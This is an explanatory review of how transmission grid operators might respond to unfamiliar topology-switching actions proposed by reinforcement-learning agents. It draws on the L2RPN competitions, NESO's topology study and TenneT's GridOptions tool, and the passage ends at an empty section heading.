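# Whether grid operators accept unfamiliar switching actions proposed by reinforcement-learning agents

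## Why control rooms use few switching actions, and how learning agents came to propose others

A transmission grid is the network of high-voltage lines that carries electricity from power stations to cities and factories. The company that runs it is called a transmission system operator (TSO), such as RTE in France or TenneT in the Netherlands. The people who run it hour by hour from a control room are called operators or dispatchers. Much of their work is keeping the power on every line within safe limits. They can pay power stations to change their output, or they can open and close switches to reroute the power.

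Switching costs next to nothing, yet operators use only a small set of switching actions. Since 2019 researchers have trained reinforcement-learning (RL) agents to relieve overloaded lines by switching. These programs learn by trial and error in a simulator which action to take in each state of the grid. They can propose unfamiliar actions, meaning ones that the grid's operators have rarely or never used. Whether operators refuse, accept or learn from these proposals is far from settled. The evidence on RL agents comes from simulators, and the evidence from control rooms is about optimisation tools, which search for switching plans by calculation.

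### Congestion and its remedies

Power spreads over every path open to it, so nobody can send it down a chosen line. Between parallel paths, it divides in inverse proportion to their reactance, which is roughly the opposition a line offers to alternating current. Each line also has a thermal limit. Above that limit, the conductor overheats and sags towards the ground (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*), and it is often better to disconnect the line than to let it suffer permanent damage. But its power then moves to the remaining lines and may overload them.

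In *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading*, Ramapuram Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues (2021) simulated such a cascade on a grid of 14 substations, with no switching actions taken. One overloaded line disconnected, and a second followed ten minutes later. Five minutes after that, two more lines, loaded to 312 and 174 per cent of their limits, disconnected at the same time, cutting off part of the grid from the rest.

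To prevent this, TSOs follow a rule called N-1 security, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. A line carrying 90 MW against a limit of 100 MW still breaks the rule if the loss of a neighbouring line would push its flow to 130 MW. The term "congestion" covers both a flow that is above the limit now and one that would exceed it after a single failure.

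The usual remedy is redispatch, in which the TSO pays some power plants to produce more and others less. A cheaper alternative is a topology action, which changes how the elements of the grid connect, either by line switching or by bus splitting. Line switching takes a line out of service, or returns it, to redirect flows. Bus splitting divides a substation, where lines, generators and transformers meet, into two electrical nodes. Each of these elements connects to one of the substation's busbars, usually two, which are joined by a switch called a coupler. The substation behaves as a single node until the coupler is opened. The reference topology is the standard configuration to which a control room returns by default, often with every coupler closed.

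### Two lines and one coupler

In a simple example, a substation has two 100 MW generators and supplies a city through two parallel lines. Each line can carry 120 MW, and line 2 has three times the reactance of line 1. Generator 1 and line 1 are connected to the first busbar, and generator 2 and line 2 to the second.

With the coupler closed, the 200 MW leaves from a single node. Line 1 carries 150 MW and line 2 carries 50 MW, so line 1 runs at 125 per cent of its limit while line 2 has 70 MW to spare. The coupler carries 50 MW from the second busbar to the first.

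An operator could redispatch. Line 1 carries three quarters of the two generators' combined output, so that output has to fall to 160 MW to bring line 1 back to 120 MW. The TSO pays for the 40 MW reduction and also pays a plant on the city's side of the lines to generate the missing power.

The operator could instead open the coupler. Each generator would then feed only one line, and each line would carry 100 MW. This would remove the overload and still deliver all 200 MW to the city, without changing any generator's output.

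The split has a drawback when a line fails. Losing either line also cuts off the generator behind it, which immediately leaves the city 100 MW short. With the coupler closed, losing a line would put 200 MW on the other, which can carry only 120 MW, so neither arrangement passes the N-1 rule. In the closed arrangement, both generators stay connected at first. If someone can cut output by 80 MW quickly enough, the city keeps 120 MW; otherwise the second line fails too and the city loses everything. In the split arrangement, the surviving line stays within its limit at 100 MW, but no quick reaction can bring the stranded generator back. The better choice depends on the reserves near the city and how fast the generators can reduce output, neither of which an operator can determine from the flow on the two lines.

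Some researchers rule such splits out in advance. *Security-Constrained Substation Reconfiguration Considering Busbar and Coupler Contingencies* (Rajaei and Cremer, 2026) requires at least two lines on each busbar after a split, so that no single line failure can isolate a busbar. Under that rule, a substation needs at least four lines to be split, so the one in the example could not be.

Splitting the substation can also be hard to reverse. In the usual approximation, the flow on a line equals the difference in voltage angle between its ends divided by its reactance. With the coupler closed, the angle between the substation and the city is 150 units (150 × 1, or 50 × 3). After the split, it is 100 units for the first busbar and 300 for the second, so the two busbars are 200 units apart, more than the angle between the substation and the city before the split. Closing a coupler across a large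 angle sends a surge through it. An operator might open this coupler in seconds but be unable to close it again without first changing the generators' output.

### Why operators keep to a few configurations

Control rooms use few switching actions partly because the number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the size of a substation. With two busbars, *n* elements can be arranged in 2ⁿ ways, but half of these only swap the names of the busbars, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹. Van der Sar and colleagues also discard arrangements in which a busbar has loads, generators or batteries but no line. If the substation has *m* such elements, 2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵐ − 1) usable arrangements remain. A substation with three lines, one generator and one load has 16 − 3 = 13 usable arrangements, while one with eight lines and four other elements has 2,048 − 15 = 2,033.

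These numbers multiply across a whole grid. For the IEEE 14-bus system, a very small standard test grid, *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) gives about 390 billion possible topologies, of which about 330,000 remain under N-1 security constraints. Published counts differ. Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues count 1.4 billion bus arrangements for a 14-substation grid, then multiply by about a million for line switching. Either count is too large to work through by hand, and in *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues blame this "combinatorial explosion" for how little TSOs use topology actions.

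Validating a configuration takes more than a fast computer, because engineers must study more than the steady flow of power before they trust it. In *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026) point out that each candidate also needs short-circuit and dynamic studies. They conclude that it is practical to consider only a few topologies that engineers have studied beforehand. They say operating practice developed around a limited set of recurring network states because flows from fossil-fuel plants to big cities were largely predictable. Wind and solar power have made flows less predictable.

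Control rooms may be able to benefit from switching with only a few well-chosen topologies. Earlier work had found that the same few topologies tend to be best under many different conditions. Bastianel and colleagues built on this by picking the four most recurrent topologies for each of two pairs of substations on a simulated 118-bus grid. Choosing among those four cut total generation costs by up to 0.147 per cent compared with leaving the topology unchanged. This is a small saving on one test grid, and no operator took part.

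In Germany, the need for validation limits the range of switching actions that operators use. Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* that German TSOs mostly satisfy the harder constraints by keeping to a default topology that has long worked. If they depart from it, they must recheck all the relevant constraints. The paper lists fourteen constraints on topology actions and whether a mixed-integer linear program, the kind of optimiser German TSOs use, can include each one directly. The middle column below adds an explanation of each constraint in plain language.

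| Constraint | What is at stake | Direct in the optimiser? |
|---|---|---|
| Current and voltage limits, before and after a failure | Overloads, damaged equipment | Yes |
| The same limits in neighbouring and lower-voltage grids | Moving the problem next door | Yes |
| Short-circuit current | Whether breakers can interrupt a fault | No |
| Grid connectedness | No part of the grid left stranded | Yes |
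| System stability | Behaviour in the seconds after a disturbance | No |
| Scheduled equipment outages | Elements out for maintenance | Yes |
| Equipment wear | Damage from frequent switching | No |
| Effort of validating the action | Engineers' time for studies | No |
| Effort of carrying it out | Number and difficulty of the steps | No |
| Fit with topology actions already planned | Undoing or blocking the next step | No |
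| Availability of operators and maintenance staff | Someone to do it, or to go to the site | No |
| Switching sequence | Safe states on the way to the new topology | No |
| Grid restoration procedures | The plan for restarting after a blackout | No |
| Service life of switches | A finite number of operations | No |

Ten of the fourteen constraints are marked "no", which here means only that the constraint is soft, is a complicated if-then rule, or depends on data that the congestion software does not hold. A better tool could handle some of them. Until then, someone has to check them outside the model, so Gardner and colleagues later built an interface for editing an optimiser's proposals.

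An operator who rejects a proposal may be right to do so. For example, a tool might recommend closing a coupler that the control room normally keeps open. The load-flow model, which calculates the steady flow on each line, shows every line within its limit, but closing the coupler would raise the short-circuit current above what the substation's breakers can interrupt. An evaluation based only on line flows would count the refusal as a missed saving. It would make the same mistake with a split that is within limits in its final state but causes an overload during the switching. A low acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence of prejudice against new actions unless one also knows which constraints the tool covered and what information the operator had that the tool lacked.

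Gardner and colleagues treat the nine operational constraints, those in the table from scheduled outages down, as generally a matter of operators' preferences, and hence of acceptance. That seems fair for staff time or the number of steps. Their simulation produced a twelve-hour plan with 76 topology actions, which they did not expect operators to accept because of the effort of switching and validating. The preference label fits restoration procedures and switching sequences much less well, since those can determine whether customers keep power.

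Keeping the familiar configuration is also a choice of topology, and it should get the same checks as a change. In the two-line example, an accidental opening of the coupler is harmless and even removes the overload. But on 8 January 2021, the trip of a single heavily loaded coupler at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia started a cascade that split the European grid into two areas. According to Rajaei and Cremer, the substation had stayed in its existing configuration after a planned outage took one line out of service, and the security analysis had not included the loss of the coupler. Moving one other line to the second busbar would have reduced the load on the coupler.

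### What NESO found about searching by hand

In June 2025 the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's high-voltage grid, began a five-month, £300,000 study of automated topology optimisation with the consultancy EY. NESO's *NIA Project Registration and PEA Document* (2025) describes the existing practice as "a wholly manual process" in which an experienced engineer who knows the system identifies changes that might ease a constraint. It also states that optimising by hand for all constraints is impossible because of the number of permutations and the business rules that surround them.

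The project team interviewed six vendors of optimisation tools and nine TSOs in Europe, the United States, Asia and Australia. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, published in December 2025, describes the long-standing practice, at NESO and abroad, of carrying out one topology action, or in rare cases two, from a set that engineers have identified beforehand. Engineers using manual methods begin to struggle when they look for good combinations of two or three actions. NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2025) goes further, calling the calculation "prohibitively complex" at that point.

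Two or three actions is well short of what an optimiser or an agent can combine, so a proposal can be new to a control room simply because it combines four steps that operators know well separately. NESO warns that the actions in an optimal set belong together, because the effect of carrying out only some of them bears no relation to the result that the solver calculated. An operator who accepts two familiar steps and drops an unfamiliar third may get less benefit than the plan predicted, or cause a new overload.

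The potential savings are hard to estimate. NESO estimates that a tool which searched only two or three actions deep could save a further 1 to 3 per cent, which it puts at £75 million a year. That figure appears to be the top of the range, since it is 3 per cent of NESO's 2023/24 balancing costs of £2,506 million; 1 per cent would be about £25 million. NESO says the estimate comes from tests it ran in 2020 and 2021 with NewGrid, a vendor of switching software, in which one optimisation saved £425,000. University studies have reported reductions in constraint costs of up to 50 per cent, but with so many simultaneous actions that NESO considers them impractical for a control room.

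People still do much of the checking. According to NESO, no tool yet handles thermal, voltage and stability constraints together, automatically and accurately, at the scale of a real grid. Thirteen TSOs were using partly developed versions, mostly for planning ahead, and a support team often ran the simulations and then advised the operators.

Contrary to assumptions, according to the report, operators "are not apprehensive to AI-based solutions if they aid taskwork". This is encouraging but weak evidence that they would accept unfamiliar switching actions. The remark is a single line in a summary of interviews with TSOs, with no count of the operators asked and no description of what they had used. Operators who are willing to work with a tool might still refuse to carry out a switching action they have never seen.

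### How an agent learns, and what its reward leaves out

People applied RL to grid operation because they hoped it would find switching actions that operators overlook, so some unfamiliar proposals were to be expected and even wanted. In 2019 RTE launched a competition, Learning to Run a Power Network, and invited researchers to train agents on simulated grids. Van der Sar and colleagues describe the attraction as cheap flexibility that human operators may currently miss.

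An agent learns by acting repeatedly in a simulator. At each step, the simulator presents a state, which consists of the flow on each line, the output of each generator, the demand and the current topology. The agent picks one of the actions open to it (its action set). The simulator then calculates the new flows, moves the clock forward five minutes and returns a number called the reward. Over many simulated weeks, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, to maximize the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which one neural network (the critic) estimates how much reward to expect from a given state and another (the actor) chooses the actions. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat an action in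 similar states if it turned out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it turned out worse.

The actions an agent learns to prefer depend on what its reward measures. Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues gave their agent the task of minimizing total line loading, which is the current on each line divided by its limit, summed over all lines and time steps, while keeping every line within its limit. In the two-line example, with megawatts standing in for current, the total is 1.67 with the coupler closed (150/120 + 50/120) and also 1.67 with it open (100/120 + 100/120). Opening the coupler is better only because leaving it closed overloads one line.

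The reward doesn't depend on what operators have done before. A split that the control room makes every winter and one that nobody has ever made get the same reward if they produce the same flows. The agent also starts by trying actions, without a control room's habits. Designers can add a preference for familiar actions, for example by penalizing each departure from the reference topology or shortening the action set. Several competition agents have a hand-written rule that returns the grid to its reference topology once the danger has passed. Such a rule limits how long the grid stays in an unusual configuration, but it doesn't affect which configuration the agent picks in the first place.

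The simulator's rules matter as much as the reward. By default, as van der Sar and colleagues note, these rules are N-0, meaning that the agent has to survive the grid as it stands but doesn't have to prepare for the next failure. An agent trained that way could split the substation in the example repeatedly without ever encountering the stranded generator. Later competitions added an opponent that attacks lines, which pushes agents towards safer choices but is still less thorough than a TSO's check of each possible single failure. NESO notes that machine-learning methods in general can find novel strategies and are hard for people to interpret. This combination is awkward for a control room, because operators most need the reasons for an action when nobody there has tried it.

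### Three senses of "unfamiliar"

People call a switching action unfamiliar in three different situations, and what would make a refusal reasonable differs between them.

The action may be new only to the operator on shift. Colleagues may have used it for years, or the control room may use it only in a season or during an outage that this operator has not yet worked through. Studies of the action already exist, and other operators have experience with it. Training would help, as would a record of when the control room last used the action and how it went.

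The action may be new to the grid, either because nobody has run the resulting configuration or because nobody has combined these individually ordinary steps. The short-circuit and stability studies may then not exist, and even a clear explanation from the agent does not replace them. An operator who refuses such an action at night, when no engineer is free to do the studies, is hard to fault. Refusal is harder to justify if the tool proposed the action a day ahead and there was time to check it.

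An action may also fall outside written procedure. Rajaei and Cremer write that substation topology is based on "experience or predefined manuals", and these can differ. An operator may know from long practice that a certain split works although no manual mentions it, or a manual may prescribe an action that no one now on the rota has carried out. When the manual is the obstacle, the operator's opinion of the action may hardly matter, because the decision depends on who has the authority to depart from procedure and who is responsible if there is a blackout.

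An RL agent's proposal can be unfamiliar in all three ways at once, so a trial that reports only that operators declined it doesn't show whether they needed practice, a study or permission.

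## Competition agents and the narrowing of their action sets

Most RL agents for grid switching came out of RTE's Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions or run in Grid2Op, the simulator RTE provides for the competitions. Agents there can act without an operator's approval. The leading agents still have short lists of permitted actions and rules that keep the grid near its reference topology. Their designers added these restrictions because they improved scores or sped up training. Those gains don't show whether the restrictions also make an agent's proposals easier for a control room to accept.

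### What an agent sees and how it scores

The first competition, in 2019, used a grid of 14 substations and allowed only topology actions. In 2020 the organisers moved to 36 substations and added planned maintenance. Later that year they added an opponent that disconnects lines, opened a second track on a 118-substation grid and let agents redispatch. The 2021 edition rewarded agents for raising an alarm when they were about to fail. The 2022 and 2023 editions used the 118-substation grid with an energy mix imagined for 2050, in which fossil fuels supply less than 3 per cent.

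At each step on the 118-substation grid, the agent receives a list of 4,295 numbers, according to Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2024) in *HUGO*. The list includes flows, topology, voltages and planned maintenance. The agent may then reconfigure one substation and switch one line, and each needs a cooldown period before it can change again. Grid2Op also lets the agent try out an action on a forecast of the next step, and most of the successful agents use this to check several candidates before they act.

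A line that stays above its limit for three steps disconnects. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) point out that a line that trips from overload stays out for at least ten steps, while a line that the agent disconnects can return after three. An agent can therefore gain by disconnecting an overloaded line before it trips. A run ends early if a generator or a load loses its connection to the grid. It also ends if the power-flow calculation finds no solution, which sometimes happens when the grid is far from its original topology.

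The score is −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing as well as an agent that never acts, and 80 for finishing every scenario. The last 20 points are for keeping energy losses and operating costs low. The score does not include switching steps or the engineering studies behind them, so an agent could rearrange a different substation every five minutes for a week and lose no points for the switching itself.

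### From 66,918 actions to 208

On the 36-substation grid, an agent has about 67,000 bus-splitting actions (published counts differ slightly). Lehna and colleagues found in 2023 that more than 97.9 per cent of them are configurations of a single substation. That share is consistent with a substation of 17 elements, which has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible arrangements before any exclusions. Because this substation accounts for so many of the actions, the 118-substation grid, which contains the 36-substation grid, has only a few thousand more. Rajaei and Cremer's requirement of at least two lines on each busbar removes only about 1 per cent of the actions on the 36-substation grid.

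Designers therefore search for good actions by brute force. Many later teams adopted a method from a team called Binbinchen, which came second in one track of the later 2020 competition. Lehna and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A program called the Teacher runs through simulated scenarios and does nothing until some line passes 92.5 per cent of its limit. It then simulates all 66,918 actions, carries out the one that leaves the lowest loading on the most heavily loaded line, and records it.
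2. After many scenarios, a researcher sorts the recorded actions by how often each came up and keeps the top of the list. Binbinchen kept 208. Of these, 62 came from runs in which the program cut important lines on purpose.
3. A second program, the Tutor, plays through scenarios with only the short list and always takes the action with the best simulated result. A neural network, the Junior, learns to imitate its choices.
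4. The RL agent proper, the Senior, starts from the Junior's weights and improves by trial and error.

In Lehna and colleagues' version, the trained agent ranks the actions by probability and simulates them in that order until one brings the loading below its threshold.

Van der Sar and colleagues collected the sizes of such lists across the competitions and later papers. A selection shows how drastic the cuts are.

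| Agent | Substations in grid | Bus-splitting actions available | Kept | How the designers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third place, first 2020 competition | 36 | 66,810 | 300 | 200 from experience in simulation, 100 at random |
| Binbinchen, later 2020 competition | 36 | 66,810 | 208 | Most frequent winners of a brute-force search |
| Lehna and colleagues, 2023 | 36 | 66,810 | 508 | The same, with a search for N-1-secure actions added |
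| Winner, 2022 | 118 | 72,957 | 2,000 | Brute-force search |
| Second place, 2022 | 118 | 72,957 | 314 | Brute-force search |
| Winner, 2023 | 118 | 72,957 | 1,516 | Brute-force search, including line attacks and N-1 |
| Lehna and colleagues, 2024 (HUGO) | 118 | 72,957 | 2,030 | The 2022 winner's list plus 30 actions from RTE |

The winner of the first 2020 competition was an exception, keeping 99.8 per cent of the actions. Its neural network learned to pick the resulting topology instead of scoring every action separately, so having many actions was less of a problem.

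Like the reward, brute-force search selects for usefulness in simulation and ignores familiarity. An action makes the list if it repeatedly produces the lowest peak loading five minutes ahead. Of the lists in the table, only HUGO's includes actions that a TSO clearly chose, and those 30 actions make up 1.5 per cent of it. Even an expert may choose an action because engineers consider it effective, rather than because operators often carry it out.

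A short list could still help a control room, because engineers could study each action in advance. If a short-circuit and stability study took one hour per action, 208 actions would take 26 working days and 66,918 would take more than thirty years. But an agent also applies actions one after another, and two actions together can cause problems that neither causes alone. The 208 actions form somewhat fewer than 21,528 possible pairs, since two configurations of the same substation exclude each other.

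Learning matters less than one might expect. The team that came second in 2022 searched its 314 actions directly, after its attempts at RL had done no better. The third-placed agent didn't learn either. Whenever the grid was in danger, it tried 1,000 random combinations of line switching and redispatch. Lehna and colleagues found in 2023 that an improved rule-based agent performed about as well as the RL agent, whose main advantage was speed. So when one of these agents proposes a strange action, the strangeness usually comes from the search that built its list of actions. Training affects when the agent proposes an action but can't add one that the search left out.

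### What a shorter list costs

Van der Sar and colleagues measured the effect of list length on a grid of 14 substations, small enough for an agent to use every action. They gave four action lists to a greedy agent, which simulates every action on its list and takes the best, and to an RL agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common algorithm in this field. The scenarios lasted about four weeks and had no opponent. The RL figures are averages over five training runs.

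| Actions allowed | Scenarios completed, greedy | Scenarios completed, RL | Different actions used, greedy | Different actions used, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 100% | 74.6% | 90 | 43 |
| 133 | 100% | 78.6% | 65 | 28 |
| 73 | 98% | 53.6% | 52 | 35 |
| 9 | 19% | 27.0% | 8 | 5 |

After the first cut, from 178 actions to 133, the greedy agent still completed every scenario, and it switched at five substations instead of ten. Much of the variety in its behaviour had been unnecessary, because other actions worked equally well. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict an agent to familiar actions, at least on this small grid, because an unfamiliar action may have a familiar substitute that is nearly as good.

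Cutting the action set to 73 hardly affected the greedy agent's performance but greatly reduced the RL agent's. Some of that loss seems to come from training, since the RL agent did better on the same 73 actions with different training settings. With only nine actions, both agents failed in most scenarios.

When an opponent attacked lines, the ranking changed, and the nine-action list gave both agents their longest survival, perhaps because it contained sturdier configurations. But no agent completed any scenario under attack, and even the best survived for only about a tenth of the time, so this is weak evidence for very short lists.

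None of these lists directly measures how much performance an agent loses when it is limited to actions operators already know. Three of them follow from rules about which elements may share a busbar. The nine-action list comes from an earlier agent whose designers didn't document how they chose it. A list of the same length taken from a control room's switching log could perform better, because operators have already found the substations that matter, or worse, because their habits formed when the grid had different flows.

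Van der Sar and colleagues note that brute-force search may also exclude an action that looks poor alone but works well as the first of two. Ranking actions by how often they win has a similar weakness, since an action that rescues the grid only during a rare outage will rank low. Operators are probably also least familiar with such actions. The agent that won both tracks of the later 2020 competition addressed this by keeping two lists, one of 500 actions for normal use and another of 232 for when certain lines were out. In their N-1 search, Lehna and colleagues simulated each action together with the loss of each line from a chosen subset, which added 300 actions. Their agent's competition score rose from 46.9 to 49.1, although other changes also contributed.

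Designers tend to reuse earlier action lists. The 2021 winner took its list from the 2020 winner, and the second-placed team in 2021 took Binbinchen's 208 actions. The 2022 winner's 2,000 actions passed into HUGO and then into a 2025 agent. That agent learns only by imitation and, according to van der Sar and colleagues, outperformed the best RL agents on the 118-substation grid. Each of these lists came from one team's search under one set of scenarios. The 2025 agent therefore could not use a switching action excluded from the 2022 list, however useful that action might be under other conditions.

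### Waiting before acting, and returning afterwards

Nearly every agent since 2019 does nothing until the loading on some line passes a set level, the activation threshold. This threshold averages 93 per cent among the agents in van der Sar and colleagues' survey. They also tested the threshold on the 14-substation grid, again without an opponent. With a threshold of 80 per cent in both training and use, the RL agent completed 13 per cent of scenarios. Completion rose to 47 per cent with a threshold of 90 per cent, 79 per cent with a threshold of 95 per cent, and 93 per cent with a threshold of 99 per cent. The number of different actions fell from about 77 at the lowest threshold to 14 at the highest. The agent with the highest threshold therefore completed the most scenarios and would also have given operators the fewest new configurations to consider.

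That result depends on the simulator's N-0 rules. A line at 85 per cent of its limit may already violate N-1 security. An agent that waits for 99 per cent would do nothing in that case, while an operator would have to act. Designers could instead apply the threshold to the loading after each possible failure, but an agent would then act more often, and these numbers don't measure how well it would perform.

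Some agents return to the reference topology once the loading is low. They usually simulate each step back first and take it only if the loading stays acceptable. One agent makes these changes only between 3 and 6 in the morning, when the grid tends to be more stable. In van der Sar and colleagues' tests without an opponent, the best version of this return rule raised the share of completed scenarios from 79 to 89 per cent. *Managing power grids through topology actions* reports that the return rule and the N-1 search together improved the rule-based agent by 27 per cent, but it is unclear how much of that came from the return rule.

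The rule made the RL agent's proposals hardly more ordinary. In the best version, the agent still used about 27 different actions, compared with 28 without the rule, and still had as many as five substations away from the reference topology at once. The rule also adds switching, because each split is later undone and someone has to carry out both actions.

An agent can also come to depend on the return rule. When van der Sar and colleagues trained an agent with the rule and then ran it without, it completed only 34 per cent of scenarios, far fewer than an agent that had never had the rule. Something similar could happen in a control room that accepted an agent's splits but delayed reversing them, perhaps to spare the equipment or because the voltage angle across an open coupler had become too large to close it. The agent would then face topologies it had rarely encountered in training, and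 its next proposals could be worse.

### Aiming for whole topologies

Most agents choose one substation change at a time, but Lehna and colleagues point out that operators consider a combination of changes over several steps. Their agent, HUGO, therefore aims for one of a list of complete configurations, called target topologies. The idea came partly from Viebahn and colleagues' work on TenneT's GridOptions tool.

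Lehna and colleagues built the list by running a greedy agent through many scenarios and counting how many steps it left each topology unchanged. They kept the 500 topologies with the highest counts. When the highest line loading is between 85 and 95 per cent, the new agent simulates the move to each of the 500, picks one that would bring the loading below 85 per cent, and switches to it one substation at a time. Above 95 per cent it uses single actions from its trained network, and below 80 per cent it tries to return to the reference topology.

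On the 118-substation grid, with an opponent and 20 random seeds, the mean competition score rose from 37.1 to 41.3. Median survival rose from 988 to 1,232 of the 2,016 steps in a simulated week. Acting earlier doesn't explain the gain, because the older agent scored only 33.1 when Lehna and colleagues retrained it to act from 85 per cent.

Most of the targets were close to the reference topology. Of the 50 that the agent used most, 47 changed only one or two substations, though the second most popular changed four. The same few substations kept appearing, one of them in 13 of the 50. This agrees with Bastianel and colleagues' results with an optimiser. For a control room, it is probably the most promising result from the competitions, because engineers could study a few dozen whole configurations in advance and operators could practise them, while the agent would only have to choose among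 them. But a target close to the reference topology can still be unfamiliar, since even a single split can be one that nobody has made. Lehna and colleagues also selected their targets by how long a simulated agent stayed in them, without asking operators which ones they knew.

### Penalties for distance and for switching

Designers can instead build a preference for ordinary operation into the reward. The agent that came third in both tracks of the later 2020 competition received a higher reward for staying near the reference topology, although this term had a weight of 20, compared with 200 for avoiding overloads. The 2023 winner received a bonus of 4 for doing nothing, while the line-loading term in its reward never exceeds 2.

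In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025) treat the trade-off more systematically. Their agent receives three separate rewards at each step:

- The first grows with the spare capacity on the lines.
- The second depends on D, the number of substations with at least one element away from its default busbar. It is positive when D is zero, slightly negative up to a set threshold and more negative beyond it.
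- The third penalizes the number of switching actions within a fixed interval, such as an hour or a day.

Training combines the three objectives in a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1. An outer procedure selects each new combination of weights for the largest expected improvement, producing a set of agents with different priorities. In principle, a control room could then pick an agent that switches rarely, or one that stays close to the reference topology.

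The best of these agents was 30 per cent more successful than an agent trained on line loading alone at preventing grid failure when lines were lost, and 20 per cent more effective with less training. On this evidence, restraint need not make the grid less secure. But the test grid had only five substations, and the final test used two scenarios. Lautenbacher and colleagues also selected the agent from each set that kept the grid running longest, so some of the advantage may come from having several to choose from.

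The deviation penalty doesn't measure familiarity either, because D counts a routine split the same as an unprecedented one. A penalty based on how often operators had used each configuration would be easy to add to such a reward if the TSO kept usable records.

### Ranked suggestions for an operator

The agents described so far act on their own. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) presents one adapted to advise an operator. The paper comes from enliteAI, a company in Vienna whose agent won the 2022 competition. That agent learned with a version of AlphaZero, which explores sequences of actions as a branching tree and trains a network on the promising branches. With a redispatch optimiser added, it kept the simulated grid running in 82 per cent of cases, against 75 per cent for redispatch alone, and cut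 redispatching costs by 60 per cent.

In the proposed control-room version, a monitor checks the grid for unsafe states. When it predicts an overload, the agent searches for single actions or short sequences that would relieve it and shows the operator a ranked list. The ranking reflects how well each candidate relieves the overload and whether the resulting state would meet N-1 security. The operator can test a candidate in a load-flow simulation, and no action takes effect on the live grid until the operator confirms it. The suggestions appear in less than three seconds, so consulting them takes the operator little time.

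In the simulations, the agent also automatically returns the grid to its reference topology and resets the generators to their planned output once the grid is safe. The workflow for operators begins only when the grid becomes unsafe, so it is unclear who would approve these recovery steps.

The most interesting addition is a preference parameter, α, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the agent uses only redispatch, and at 1 it uses only topology actions. At low values above 0, it picks a topology action only if that is substantially better than redispatch. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested five settings on 246 simulated days with congestion on the 118-substation grid. The table gives remaining congestion as a share of congestion with no action, switching as a share of the topology-only amount, and redispatch as a share of the redispatch-only amount.

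| α | Remaining congestion | Switching operations | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.8% | 95.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

A moderate amount of switching replaces most of the redispatch. Between α = 0.25 and 0.5, each additional percentage point of switching reduces redispatch by about 1.4 points. The reduction falls to 0.6 points between 0.5 and 0.75, and to about 0.2 between 0.75 and 1, where far more congestion is also left unsolved. Operators who dislike switching could therefore choose a setting near α = 0.5 and still avoid about four fifths of the redispatch. However, α gives them only coarse control, because nearly all of the change happens between 0.25 and 0.75, and the paper includes only one setting in that range.

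On one difficult summer day, the agent with α = 0.5 made a switching change at 8:00, when it first predicted an overload. About an hour and a half later it added a moderate amount of redispatch, while the topology-only agent kept switching. Over the day, the α = 0.5 agent needed about 60 per cent less redispatch than the redispatch-only plan and about 80 per cent fewer switching operations than the topology-only plan.

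A low α reduces the number of topology actions an operator has to consider, but it doesn't favour familiar ones. The actions that remain are those with the largest advantage over redispatch, and some of these may be ones that nobody in the control room has tried. The agent would need a separate preference for familiar topology actions, so that it could choose a split with a long record over a slightly better one with none.

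Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested topology-only plans against forecast errors. They ran the plans with wind output 10 per cent higher or lower everywhere, or 25 per cent higher in one half of the grid and 25 per cent lower in the other. In more than three quarters of cases, the plan still relieved congestion better than doing nothing. In a small share, it made congestion much worse, with overloads that the paper calls potentially disastrous. An operator who has never seen a configuration has little basis for judging whether the plan would survive a forecast error, so a refusal may be sensible even though most of the proposals are good. The paper recommends adding such a robustness check to the operator's display.

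The paper reports no trial with operators. All its results come from simulation, and the advisory tool is a prototype connected to a simulated grid. Fuxjäger and colleagues expect smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators may prefer redispatch to switching actions that bring little benefit. They don't estimate how often an operator would reject the tool's top suggestion.

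## TenneT's GridOptions tool and its shortlist of switching plans

GridOptions suggests switching plans to operators at TenneT. *Power Grid Topology Control* calls it the first decision-support tool for topology actions to reach the control room of a real TSO. TenneT had earlier tried an RL agent on the same kind of problem, but GridOptions finds its plans by exhaustive calculation. It can produce 20 to 30 plans for each day. In the first deployment, operators got a fixed shortlist instead, partly because they would have had to study every unfamiliar plan before using it.

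### The 2022 prototype

In *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022) simulated a day on part of the 110 kV grid in the north of the Netherlands. Land there is cheap, so developers want to connect many solar parks, but the lines have little spare capacity and TenneT has few options for redispatch. In the simulated near-future scenario, keeping every coupler closed led to large overloads.

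The team allowed switching at only seven substations. This gave about 200 valid ways to reconfigure one substation, about 15,000 to reconfigure two and about 600,000 to reconfigure three. At one second per load-flow calculation, checking all the two-substation options for a single moment of the day would take about four hours, and checking all the three-substation options would take about a week.

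A greedy agent, allowed to reconfigure one substation at each time step, reduced the overloads but could not remove them because it never looked ahead. An RL agent removed them completely by reconfiguring two substations in some runs and three in others; reconfiguring only one was not enough. However, a greedy agent is a weak baseline, and the result comes from one simulated day with no operators involved.

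### From a learning agent to an exhaustive search

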